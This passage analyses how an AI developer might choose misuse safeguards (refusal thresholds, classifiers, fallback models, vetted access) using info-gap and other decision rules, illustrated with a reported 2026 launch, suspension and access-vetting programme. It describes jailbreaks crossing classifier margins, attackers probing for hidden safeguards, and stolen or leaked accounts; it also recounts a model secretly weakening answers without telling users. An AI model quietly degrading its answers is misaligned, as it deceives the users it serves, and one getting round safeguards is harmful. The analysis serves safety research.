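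Displacement reduces the benefit of a stricter filter. If half of all misuses would happen anyway with another model, the wide filter reduces losses from misuse by 4,000 units instead of 8,000, and the price of robustness rises from 5,000 to 9,000. If all of them would happen anyway, the filter prevents no misuse, and the price of robustness is the 13,000 that harmless users lose.

Counting only the harm that the model adds also changes the robustness figures. With half the misuse displaced, the narrow filter's worst loss is 7,000 + 20,000*h* and the wide filter's is 16,000 + 5,000*h*. At a critical loss of 25,000, the wide filter is still more robust, with a robustness of 1.8 compared with 0.9 for the narrow filter. But its worst loss is lower than the narrow filter's only if the error *h* exceeds 0.6, compared with about 0.17 before.

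Forcing attackers to switch models can still make misuse harder. In another of the biology cases, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger Claude models confined the work to the weakest ones, which helped mainly with clerical tasks, data analysis and study design. Anthropic judged that a stronger model would have helped much more. Displacement may prevent most of the harm when the substitute model is much weaker, but it prevents little when the substitute is equally capable.

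The number of harmful attempts a developer faces depends on its competitors' measures as well as its own. If every competitor tightened its filters and this developer kept the narrow one, its harmful attempts might double to 2,000 a month as attackers moved to it. The narrow filter's nominal loss would then be 22,000, more than the wide filter's 17,000 with the original number of attempts.

Developers can respond too. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* describes a game with a third move, in which the defender recovers after a successful attack. For a language model, this could mean closing accounts or retraining a filter, but neither undoes help already given. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so banning the account did not stop it.

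### Visible and hidden safeguards

Attackers learn from each visible refusal that an attempt has failed, and they can use that to plan the next one. A hidden safeguard, such as deliberately weakening an answer, withholds this feedback, so attacks may take more effort. Harmless users don't get the feedback either, so they don't know to appeal, reword the request or turn to another tool. The developer also loses their complaints, which help it find false blocks.

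Anthropic used both visible and hidden measures when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Users saw a notice when a cybersecurity or biology request went to a weaker model, but not when the model weakened its own answers about advanced AI development. The company disclosed the hidden measure in a paragraph of a 319-page document, calling it "not visible to the user". According to Goldman, the company defended the restriction as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

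Both the company's regular critics and safety experts who usually agree with it began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science and "anti-safety". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. The company reversed the policy the next day.

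The invented loss formula helps explain how a restriction on about 0.03% of traffic could cause so much loss. If a user who unknowingly relies on a bad answer loses 50 units instead of 1, the 300 affected requests in a million add up to a loss of 15,000 units, as much as harmless users lose under the wide filter. This total excludes losses to people who received good answers but no longer trusted them.

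Hiding a safeguard may also confuse other users more than it stops attackers. Someone who can send 12,000 test requests has a fair chance of noticing a pattern of weakened answers, while a researcher who asks one question has almost none. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer viable now that attackers have AI. It was referring to obscure internet-connected systems, but automated probing threatens hidden safeguards similarly.

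A developer can instead disclose its rules and keep only some details secret. It can tell users that a safeguard has acted and how to appeal, without revealing the exact score that triggers the safeguard. It can also announce that it reviews a random 1% of sessions without revealing which ones, much as Stranlund and Field's defender protects routes at random. Someone with a single session would have a 99% chance of avoiding review, but a group that needed 400 sessions would have only about a 2% chance of avoiding it every time. Such reviews intrude on the privacy of harmless users, and they help only if the reviewers can recognize misuse. The biology cases show that reviewers cannot always do so.

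## The same choice under other decision rules

A developer who knows how attackers respond to each safety measure still has to choose one. Info-gap theory is one rule for doing so. Other rules use the same losses but need different information, such as the average error in the estimates or the largest possible one. To compare them, suppose again that one shared deviation, now called *x*, raises every miss rate by *x* times its scale, and that *x* = 1 is what the company's red team achieved. If *x* is never below zero, the monthly losses are:

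- Narrow filter: 12,000 + 40,000*x*
- Wide filter: 17,000 + 10,000*x*
- Vetted access: 40,500 + 2,000*x*
- Withholding the model: 60,000

### Expected loss

To find an option's expected loss, the developer gives each possible value of *x* a probability, multiplies the loss at that value by the probability, and adds up the results. Because these losses rise in a straight line, the expected loss is simply the loss at the mean of *x*. A deviation that is certain to be 0.5 gives the same expected loss as a 10% chance of a deviation of 5. (The shortcut fails if *x* could exceed 24.75, where the narrow filter's loss stops rising.)

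The narrow filter has the lowest expected loss if the mean is below 1/6, or about 0.17. The wide filter has the lowest between 0.17 and 2.94, and vetted access does between 2.94 and 9.75. Above 9.75, withholding the model has the lowest expected loss.

Minimizing expected loss therefore differs from picking the option with the lowest nominal loss, which treats the mean as zero. It can also be cautious. If either attackers match the red team or the estimates are right, the wide filter has a lower expected loss than the narrow one when the chance of a match is more than one in six. The wide filter would also have the lower expected loss if there were more than a one-in-30 chance of a deviation of 5, which is about the size of the worst error in OpenAI's forecasts.

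### Maximin and minimax regret

A developer who can't give probabilities may still be willing to give a range for *x*, such as 0 to 5. Maximin then selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which for every option is its loss at *x* = 5. Minimax regret instead selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any option would have had in the same circumstances.

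| Option | Loss at *x* = 0 | Loss at *x* = 5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 12,000 | 212,000 | 161,500 |
| Wide filter | 17,000 | 67,000 | 16,500 |
| Vetted access | 40,500 | 50,500 | 28,500 |
| Withhold the model | 60,000 | 60,000 | 48,000 |

Maximin favours vetted access, which never loses more than 50,500. Minimax regret favours the wide filter. If the company chooses the wide filter and *x* turns out to be 5, it loses 16,500 more than it would have with vetted access. But if it chooses vetted access and the estimates are right, it loses 28,500 more than it would have with the narrow filter.

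Both rules depend heavily on the upper limit. Without one, maximin favours withholding, because every other option could lose more than 1,000,000 units. The next table shows what the developer must supply for each rule and which choice results from which values.

| Rule | Input | Narrow filter | Wide filter | Vetted access | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Mean of *x* | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 2.94 | 2.94 to 9.75 | Above 9.75 |
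| Maximin | Largest possible *x* | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 2.94 | 2.94 to 9.75 | Above 9.75 |
| Minimax regret | Largest possible *x* | Below 0.33 | 0.33 to 6.5 | 6.5 to 33.75 | Above 33.75 |
| Info-gap | Critical loss | 12,000 to 18,667 | 18,667 to 46,375 | 46,375 to just under 60,000 | 60,000 or more |

The rows for expected loss and maximin have the same numbers because a maximin developer in effect treats the largest possible deviation as the average one. This assumption is hard to defend if the largest deviation is very unlikely. Minimax regret is less extreme because it also counts what users lose when a precaution was unnecessary.

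Minimax regret has a different fault. An option nobody would choose can affect the result. If *x* could be as high as 6, the largest regret is 24,500 for the wide filter and 28,500 for vetted access, so the wide filter wins. If the narrow filter is no longer available, the lowest possible loss at *x* = 0 rises from 12,000 to 17,000, which reduces the largest regret for vetted access to 23,500. Vetted access then wins, although nothing about it or the wide filter has changed.

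Info-gap and maximin can lead to different choices, even though Sniedovich proved that info-gap robustness is a maximin model, because the developer supplies different inputs. Suppose the developer thinks *x* could be as high as 0.5 and needs a loss of at most 18,000. Maximin favours the wide filter, whose worst loss is 22,000 compared with 32,000 for the narrow one. Neither filter can guarantee 18,000 over that range, but info-gap favours the narrow filter because it tolerates a slightly larger error before it fails. With a shared deviation, the narrow filter is therefore at least as likely to meet the requirement. Ben-Haim argues that robust satisficing is never a worse bet than min-max under such conditions. His argument holds only if meeting the requirement is all that matters. A developer who also cares how far it misses may well prefer the wide filter.

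### When certainty costs 2,900 units

Info-gap and expected loss can disagree even when the developer knows the probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the estimates are right and a 10% chance that *x* is 0.7. The mean of *x* is then 0.07, so expected loss favours the narrow filter. If the requirement is 25,000, info-gap favours the wide filter.

| Option | Loss at *x* = 0 (90%) | Loss at *x* = 0.7 (10%) | Expected loss | Chance of a loss within 25,000 |
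|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 12,000 | 40,000 | 14,800 | 90% |
| Wide filter | 17,000 | 24,000 | 17,700 | 100% |

The company gives up an average of 2,900 units a month by choosing the wide filter, which removes a 10% chance of breaking its requirement. That is 29,000 units for each failure it avoids.

Whether this is worth paying depends on what happens when the loss passes 25,000. If 25,000 is only a target, with no further consequences for exceeding it, the extra payment isn't worthwhile. The expected loss already includes the full 40,000 that the company would lose in a bad month, so paying extra to avoid that month counts part of the harm twice.

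But a bad month may have consequences that the formula leaves out. A regulator might suspend the model, or customers might stop trusting the company. If those consequences are equivalent to more than 29,000 units, the wide filter has the lower expected loss. It also has the lower expected loss if harm gets worse as it accumulates, so that each unit above 25,000 counts as at least about 2.9 ordinary units. This could happen if, for example, a hospital can deal with one cyberattack but not with five at once.

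In both cases the developer could add the extra harm to the loss formula and then minimize expected loss. A fixed requirement is more useful when the developer knows that something very bad happens beyond a certain point but can't say how bad.

The company may also doubt that the chance of the bad case is 10%. The wide filter has the lower expected loss if that chance is above about 24%. A company that thinks the chance could easily be 25% has a reason to accept the 2,900 even if 25,000 is not a special threshold.

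Repetition weakens the case for the wide filter. Over a year, the narrow filter would lose more than the wide one only if at least three of the twelve months were bad. If monthly deviations were independent, the chance of this would be about 11%. They probably aren't, because a jailbreak that works in March may well work in April. Later months also can't make up for a disaster that closes the company down.

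With these probabilities, the wide filter improves the chance of success only if the requirement is at least 24,000 and below 40,000. At 23,000, info-gap still favours the wide filter, with a robustness of 0.6 compared with 0.275, but both filters have a 90% chance of success, so the company would pay 2,900 without improving its chance. Schwartz and colleagues recommend asking what outcome is good enough. A critique in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* objects that their article gives no method for answering this, and that nobody can answer it sensibly without knowing how much robustness each possible requirement would leave.

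### Using a set of probabilities

A developer may know too little to settle on one probability distribution but enough to rule some out. Suppose nine of ten experts put the mean of *x* at 0.5 and one puts it at 4. Gamma-minimax, a version of maximin for this situation, selects the option with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable distribution that has not been ruled out. Here that is vetted access, with an expected loss of 48,500 if the mean is 4, compared with 57,000 for the wide filter.

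One expert's view therefore determines the choice, even though the other nine disagree. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of robust satisficing, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that such rules give extreme probability distributions too much influence.

Maximality, a more permissive rule, removes an option only if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. In the example, the wide filter beats the narrow one whichever expert is right, and vetted access always beats withholding. The wide filter and vetted access both remain, so the developer has to choose between them on other grounds. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly object that a single unusual distribution can keep an option from being removed.

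### Testing imported animals for disease

Customs officials who inspect imported animals have a problem much like the developer's. Testing more animals catches more disease but costs more and produces more false alarms. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, used this problem to compare info-gap theory with maximality and with a Bayesian analysis, which minimizes expected loss.

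Their invented herd has 250 animals. Testing *m* of them costs 1,000 × (*m* − 1)², so testing ten costs 81,000. If any animal tests positive, officials destroy the whole herd at a cost of 100,000. If disease goes undetected, the resulting outbreak costs 10 million. The test detects 99.99% of diseased animals and clears 99.9% of healthy ones. Even so, testing every animal in a healthy herd has a 22% chance of producing at least one false positive.

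The main uncertainty is the probability that an animal is infected. Troffaes and Gosling tried several distributions for this probability in their Bayesian analysis. The best choice was to test two animals when the mean was 0.02% and ten when it was 0.16%, with an expected loss of about 3 million in the second case.

For the info-gap analysis, they considered every infection probability from zero up to *h* and looked for the number of tests that kept the expected loss within a limit for the largest *h*:

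| Highest acceptable expected loss | Animals to test | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1,500,000 | 5 | 0.066% |
| 3,000,000 | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4,000,000 | 13 | 0.216% |

Both methods lead to ten tests when the loss is about 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling don't find this surprising, because the two analyses assumed a similar amount of uncertainty. The table also shows that officials who accept a larger loss do more tests, which may seem backwards. Similarly, a laxer limit on the developer's losses favours vetted access or withholding. A larger acceptable loss allows a more expensive precaution, which then protects against larger errors.

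Maximality was less decisive. When the infection probability could be anything up to 0.148%, every choice from one to ten tests remained acceptable. The info-gap choice of ten tests was the most cautious of these.

Troffaes and Gosling then proved that the connection is general. Let L\*(*h*) be the lowest worst-case expected loss that any option achieves at horizon *h*. If the critical loss equals L\*(*h*), and L\* rises as soon as the horizon exceeds *h*, then the info-gap choice is the same as the gamma-minimax choice at that horizon. In the developer's case, the wide filter has the lowest worst-case expected loss at a horizon of 0.8, which is 25,000. The developer therefore chooses the wide filter whether it fixes the critical loss at 25,000 and looks for the largest horizon, or fixes the horizon at 0.8 and looks for the smallest worst-case loss.

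The conditions matter at a loss of 60,000. At a horizon of 9.75, vetted access and withholding both have this worst loss, so gamma-minimax treats them as equally good. But L\* stops rising at that horizon, because withholding never loses more than 60,000. Info-gap favours withholding, whose robustness is unlimited. Troffaes and Gosling give a similar example and think that any reasonable person would side with info-gap.

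In another of their examples, gamma-minimax does better. Two options have worst losses that jump from below the limit to above it at the same horizon, so they are equally robust. One always has a worst loss one unit lower, but info-gap gives no reason to prefer it.

A second theorem connects info-gap with maximality. If L\* rises throughout the range from zero to *h*, every option that info-gap favours for some critical loss in that range is also maximal at horizon *h*. With *h* = 5, the developer's info-gap choices are the narrow filter, the wide filter and vetted access, which are also the three maximal options. A developer who rejects info-gap as a decision rule can therefore still use robustness curves to find several options worth keeping quickly, though in general the curves may not show all of them.

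### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, which starts from many possible futures instead of a single estimate. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts simulate each strategy in every future, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and use what they learn to improve the strategies.

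Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a 2000 study of whether governments should subsidize energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon. Robalino and Lempert modeled many different energy users and generated 1,611 combinations of values for the model's uncertain quantities. They then picked out the five quantities that mattered most and compared policies by their regret. Adding subsidies to the tax could work better than the tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technology offered increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by using it. The method's last step is to search the full range of possibilities for cases that contradict the recommendation.

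A very small version for the developer could use 15 futures, combining 500, 1,000 or 2,000 harmful attempts a month with an *x* of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 5. The wide filter comes within 10,000 units of the best option in 13 of them, the narrow filter and vetted access in six each, and withholding in two. The wide filter falls further short only when *x* is 5 and there are at least 1,000 attempts a month. The company could therefore start with the wide filter and prepare to switch to vetted access if it sees signs of that combination.

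The result of 13 out of 15 would be a probability of 87% only if all 15 futures were equally likely. If the analyst had chosen deviations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 instead, vetted access would have come within 10,000 of the best option in 12 futures and the wide filter in only seven. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the general concern that a measure of robustness may implicitly assume the kind of probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out, though they think the concern may be answerable. They also compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which voters can approve any number of candidates. Each future corresponds to a voter who approves every option that does well enough in that future. Counting approvals doesn't require probabilities, but the analyst still has to choose which futures to include.

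*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied both info-gap and Robust Decision Making to a comparison of possible paths for greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions might push carbon dioxide past the level at which a major system of Atlantic ocean currents would collapse. Nobody knew what that level was, but people could learn more about it over time. According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, a draft of the study compared four strategies over 2,662 combinations of four uncertain quantities.

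The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of their analytical steps and in how they treat gains and losses and imprecise information about probabilities. The similar recommendations are reassuring, but they are limited evidence that either method is right, because both used the same climate model and any error in it would affect both.

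In his review, Sniedovich objects that with only 2,662 combinations, the researchers could have checked every one instead of measuring outwards from an estimate. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the developer if its model is small enough. He also rejects the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options, because info-gap does rank them once someone sets the requirement. That statement is closer to Ben-Haim's lecture notes, which present the theory as a tool for exploring the options.

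*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. By that definition, the wide filter is a robust choice in the earlier example with a 10% chance of a bad month. It adds 2,900 to the expected loss and reduces the loss in the bad month by 16,000. The definition makes this trade-off explicit, but calculating it requires probabilities.

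### Limiting how far the loss exceeds a target

In info-gap theory, missing the requirement by one unit counts the same as missing it by a million. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, use the same name for a different model that takes the size of the miss into account. The decision maker sets a target loss *τ* (tau) and looks for the option with the smallest number *k* for which

expected loss under P − *τ* ≤ *k* × distance from P to P̂

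for every probability distribution P under consideration. P̂ is the distribution in the available data. Long, Sim and Zhou call their measure fragility. An option may miss the target when the true distribution differs from the data, but the amount by which it misses can grow only in proportion to the difference. A small *k* means that it grows slowly.

They mostly use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In the developer's example, let P̂ be the assumption that *x* is certainly zero. The distance to any other distribution is then just the mean of *x*. If *x* can't exceed 5, an option that meets the target at *x* = 0 has

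*k* = (loss at *x* = 5 − *τ*) ÷ 5

or zero if this is negative. With a target of 25,000, *k* is 37,400 for the narrow filter and 8,400 for the wide one, so the wide filter is better, as it is in the info-gap analysis. Vetted access doesn't qualify, because its loss is above 25,000 even when the estimates are right.

With a target of 18,000, the two models rank the filters differently. Info-gap favours the narrow filter, which meets the target up to *x* = 0.15, while the wide filter meets it only up to 0.1. Long, Sim and Zhou's model favours the wide filter, with a *k* of 9,800 against 38,800 for the narrow one, because the wide filter does much less damage once both have missed the target. Taking that damage into account partly answers Sniedovich's objection that info-gap ignores everything beyond the first failure.

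Long, Sim and Zhou's model can put too little weight on meeting the target. With a target of 40,500, it favours vetted access (*k* = 2,000) over the wide filter (*k* = 5,300), even though vetted access would miss the target if its miss rate were slightly above the estimate, while the wide filter would meet it up to *x* = 2.35. A developer who treats the target as a hard limit should prefer Ben-Haim's version. One who treats it as a goal, and expects to answer for the size of any shortfall, has more reason to use Long, Sim and Zhou's.

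The target can't be lower than the loss of the best option according to the data. Long, Sim and Zhou let the decision maker set it by choosing in advance how much more loss than this to accept in exchange for robustness. They tested their model on an investment portfolio and on managing inventory in a supply network, and its solutions did better on new data than those of other models by several measures. That is encouraging for problems with plenty of past data, but a developer concerned about new kinds of misuse has no such data from which to construct P̂.

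*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) presents a newer version that limits how far the actual result, rather than the expected one, can miss the target. It measures distance as the difference between the outcome and the prediction, which is closer to Ben-Haim's approach. An option that meets the target everywhere in the range has zero fragility. In the developer's example, vetted access reaches zero fragility when the target is loosened to 50,500, which is its worst loss and the figure that made it the maximin choice.

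### Whether a prior is hidden in every choice

Bayesians argue that a developer using any rule that avoids probabilities might as well state a prior, a probability distribution chosen before the evidence comes in, so that others can criticize it. Theorems that go back to Wald's work in the 1940s show that, under fairly broad conditions, every admissible option minimizes expected loss for some prior. An option is admissible if no other option does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. A developer who chooses an admissible option is therefore already acting as if it had a prior.

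The example fits this claim, since each of the four options minimizes expected loss for some mean of *x*, and info-gap never selects an option that doesn't. Suppose the company considered a fifth option, a medium filter with a loss of 16,000 + 20,000*x*. Neither of the other filters has a lower loss for every *x*. But the narrow filter has a lower expected loss if the mean is below 0.2, and the wide filter does if the mean is above 0.1. The medium filter therefore doesn't minimize expected loss under any prior, and info-gap wouldn't select it at any critical loss either. The theorems deal with such cases by allowing random choices. Choosing the narrow filter with 25% probability and the wide one otherwise gives an expected loss of 15,750 + 17,500*x*, which is always lower than the medium filter's.

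It is less clear that this prior represents what the developer believes. When the critical loss rises from 18,000 to 25,000, the info-gap choice changes from the narrow filter to the wide one. A Bayesian who interprets both choices as minimizing expected loss would have to conclude that the developer's mean for *x* had risen from below 0.17 to above it, even though nobody had learned anything new about attackers.

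A better interpretation is that the developer values outcomes differently. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to any month within the requirement and 0 to any other. Maximizing expected value then means maximizing the chance of meeting the requirement. With a shared deviation and a requirement of 25,000, the wide filter does this under any prior. The info-gap developer is then making a questionable claim about value rather than hiding a belief about attackers. It treats a loss of 26,000 as being as bad as one of 1,000,000, and a loss of 12,000 as no better than one of 25,000.

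Critics of the Bayesian approach usually answer that nobody can defend a particular prior for misuse that hasn't happened yet. Ben-Haim quotes Wald, who wrote in 1945 that even where a prior exists, it is "usually unknown". The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle the probabilities, but still advises policymakers to make their best guess and maximize expected value. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, supporters of robust methods worry that the best policy under one guess could be catastrophic under another that the evidence also allows.

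Unlikely but very large errors make this worry serious. A 1% chance that *x* is 20 adds 0.2 to the mean, which is enough to favour the wide filter even if the estimates are right the other 99% of the time. A 0.1% chance adds only 0.02. Two experts who disagree only about this probability could therefore recommend different filters, and no test before release could show which was right.

A developer doesn't need a complete prior to choose between two options. To defend the narrow filter on expected loss, it has to argue that the average deviation will be less than a sixth of what its own red team achieved. People can debate that claim using the record of earlier releases and evidence of attackers' skill. Choosing between the wide filter and vetted access is harder. They break even when the average deviation is 2.94 times what the red team achieved, so the decision depends much more on rare,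 very large failures, for which any prior is hardest to defend.

We can't yet tell from experience which rule is best. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust methods are too new for anyone to have seen the long-term results of policies based on them. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable. A developer, however, sees some of its results within months. Before each release, it could record what every rule would have recommended, and later compare the losses. This would show which rule deals best with ordinary errors in the miss rate, but a few releases without a catastrophe would be very little evidence of which rule protects best against one.

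## Applying the analysis to thresholds, filters and access

A refusal threshold works only if harmful requests look worse than harmless ones. A filter also needs the right hazards on its list, and vetted access works only if account holders are who they appear to be. A robustness figure covers only some of the ways these conditions can fail.

### Moving a refusal threshold

If a system refuses requests at a lower score, it blocks more harmful ones but also more harmless ones. An error-rate curve plots the miss rate against the false-block rate for every threshold. With the costs in the invented example, one percentage point of either error adds 10,000 units a month, so the nominal loss is lowest at the threshold where the two rates have the smallest sum.

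| Threshold | False-block rate | Miss rate | Nominal loss | Loss if the miss rate is 1.5 points higher | Loss if the miss rate is four times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.25% | 1% | 12,500 | 27,500 | 42,500 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Strict | 1% | 0.25% | 12,500 | 27,500 | 20,000 |

If all the estimated miss rates are too low by the same number of percentage points, the middle threshold is still the best, and an info-gap curve adds only the size of the error that threshold can tolerate. If the errors grow in proportion to the miss rate, the strict threshold becomes better than the middle one once the true rates are more than double the estimates. The company could also learn this from the ordinary curve by trying a few different costs of a misuse, because doubling that cost changes the loss exactly as doubling every miss rate does.

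An info-gap curve is more useful if the company can measure how far attackers shift the scores. In the table, each row halves the miss rate of the row above. A disguise that lowers harmful requests' scores by one row would therefore double the miss rate at every threshold, and a red team can record how many rows its best disguises shift the scores. At a critical loss of 25,000, the lenient threshold tolerates a shift of 1.2 rows, the middle one 2 and the strict one 2.6. These figures share a scale because the same classifier produces all the scores, so the company avoids the judgment about relative scales that decided much of the comparison between the narrow and wide filters. If a jailbreak makes a harmful request look completely harmless, though, only a threshold that refuses everything will stop it.

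### What a filter covers

Anthropic explains its cybersecurity classifiers with a diagram that resembles a horizon of uncertainty. The diagram orders requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with a safety margin and then ambiguous work, such as searching for vulnerabilities, in between. A minor jailbreak gets an attacker only into the margin or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

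Widening the margin provides a kind of robustness, because attackers must disguise their requests better to cross it. It helps most against disguises that people improve gradually, and least against a universal jailbreak, which crosses the whole margin at once.

A wide margin around one subject also gives no protection in another. Anthropic's September report on misuse sorts its cases into seven areas. Fable 5's launch classifiers covered three of them: cyber operations, biological misuse and distillation. The other four (surveillance, influence operations, conventional weapons and fraud) were left to its remaining safeguards, which include refusal training and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards. An analyst who calculates robustness from the classifiers' miss rates should state which areas the figure leaves out.

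### Refusing or handing over to a weaker model

When a filter stops a request, the system can refuse it or let a weaker model answer. In the tests that Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes, Opus 4.8 usually took over cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 took over biology tasks. A fallback model has to be weak only in the subject that the filter covers, so a developer can choose a different one for each hazard class.

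A fallback to a weaker model reduces the loss to harmless users, but it may also help attackers. In the invented example, the wide filter stops 998 harmful attempts and 15,000 harmless requests a month. If a fallback halves the loss from each false block, it reduces the total loss by 7,500 units a month. It is therefore worth having only if the weaker model adds less than about 7.5 units of harm per harmful attempt, which is under 1% of the harm from a successful misuse. This condition is easy to meet if attackers could have used the weaker model directly, because most of the harm they do with the fallback would have happened anyway. It is much harder to meet if the weaker model isn't available elsewhere or has fewer safeguards when it acts as a fallback.

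Weaker models can still be used to cause harm. The cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos model. The cases show that people misuse the family of models that takes over after a block. They are little evidence that Fable's safeguards work, because the report covers nine months and Fable was available for only about two of them.

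### Checking people instead of requests

As the fraud example showed, vetted access can prevent even a misuse that nobody has thought of, but only if the vetting works. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how the company vets security professionals. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
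| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations applying for the upper two tiers must attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. The US government helps review applications for the top tier.

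Each additional user is another possible source of a leak. In April 2026 Anthropic limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, recounts a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks, but still had access about two weeks later. David Lindner, a security executive, said a leak "was bound to happen" and thought that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

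A simple calculation supports Lindner's point. If each user has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 2.5% with 25 users and over 99% with 5,000. Anthropic's limits apply to each organization separately, so 100 organizations with 25 users each would together have a 92% chance of at least one leak.

Honest users can also lose control of their accounts. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains how malware copies the cookie that keeps a browser logged in. The thief then appears to be already logged in, so two-factor authentication doesn't help. Nothing suggests that the hijacked accounts were vetted, but the same method could work on a vetted account. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a login method that resists phishing. This protects the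 login, but not necessarily a cookie that malware copies afterwards. Only the top tier requires managed devices with malware protection.

An account theft doesn't fit the gradual errors in the invented example. At a critical loss of 50,000, vetted access has a robustness of 4.75, which corresponds to 10 successful misuses a month. One person with a stolen account could reach that number in an hour. If the thief made 100 successful attempts, the loss would rise from 40,500 to 140,500. A filter that still checked vetted users' requests and missed 5% of the thief's attempts would limit the loss to about 45,500. Anthropic combines the two measures in this way. It prohibits activities such as extortion in every tier, and approved users may still have some requests blocked. But the filter again depends on recognizing harmful requests.

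| Measure | What it depends on | How it fails | Protection against an unlisted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal threshold | Harmful requests scoring higher than harmless ones | Disguises that lower the score | Only if the request happens to look suspicious |
| Filter | The right list of hazards and a classifier that recognizes them | New hazard classes, universal jailbreaks | Little, unless it resembles a listed hazard |
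| Vetted access | Sound vetting and secure accounts | Dishonest users, leaks, stolen sessions | Good while those conditions hold |

Vetted access also gives the developer power over other people's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The loss formula can include the work that excluded defenders can't do, but it doesn't show whether the company excluded them fairly.

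### Claude Fable 5 as a sequence of decisions

Anthropic has not reported using info-gap theory. The table shows what an analyst could have written down at each stage, reconstructed from the company's public statements. The requirements are partly guesses.

| Decision in 2026 | Estimate | Requirement | Deviation to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June: release Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing | Risk comparable to that of models already in use | Attackers with more time or skill than the testers |
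| 12 June: US directive and suspension | One reported bypass, which exposed minor vulnerabilities | Unpublished; possibly no known bypass | How far others could extend the technique |
| 1 July: return with a new classifier | The reported technique fails in over 99% of cases | A level of risk that the government also accepts | Variants that the classifier doesn't recognize |
| 7 August: narrower biology margin | 85% fewer biology fallbacks, with harmful requests still generally blocked | No significant help towards a biological weapon | Dangerous research disguised as a health question |
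| October and November: wider access to Mythos | Almost all approved users are genuine defenders | More benefit to defenders than to attackers | Stolen, shared or wrongly approved accounts |

Shortly before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". A reviewer would want to know which test results justified the change.

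The requirement in the first row comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which the company published three days later. A requirement of this kind depends on what competitors release, so if they release riskier models, a developer can accept more risk and still meet it.

On the evening of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

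The government's letter gave no details of its concern. If the government required that no bypass exist, probably no model could have complied, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would halt new releases across the industry. In info-gap terms, a requirement that leaves no room for error gives every released model a robustness of zero. But the government may have worried that other people could extend the technique to something more dangerous, which would make a short suspension to investigate easier to defend. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

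The suspension affected more people than the order required because the company had no way to apply it selectively. Ten days later, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for identification. A developer that wants to be able to restrict access for certain groups has to build the means in advance.

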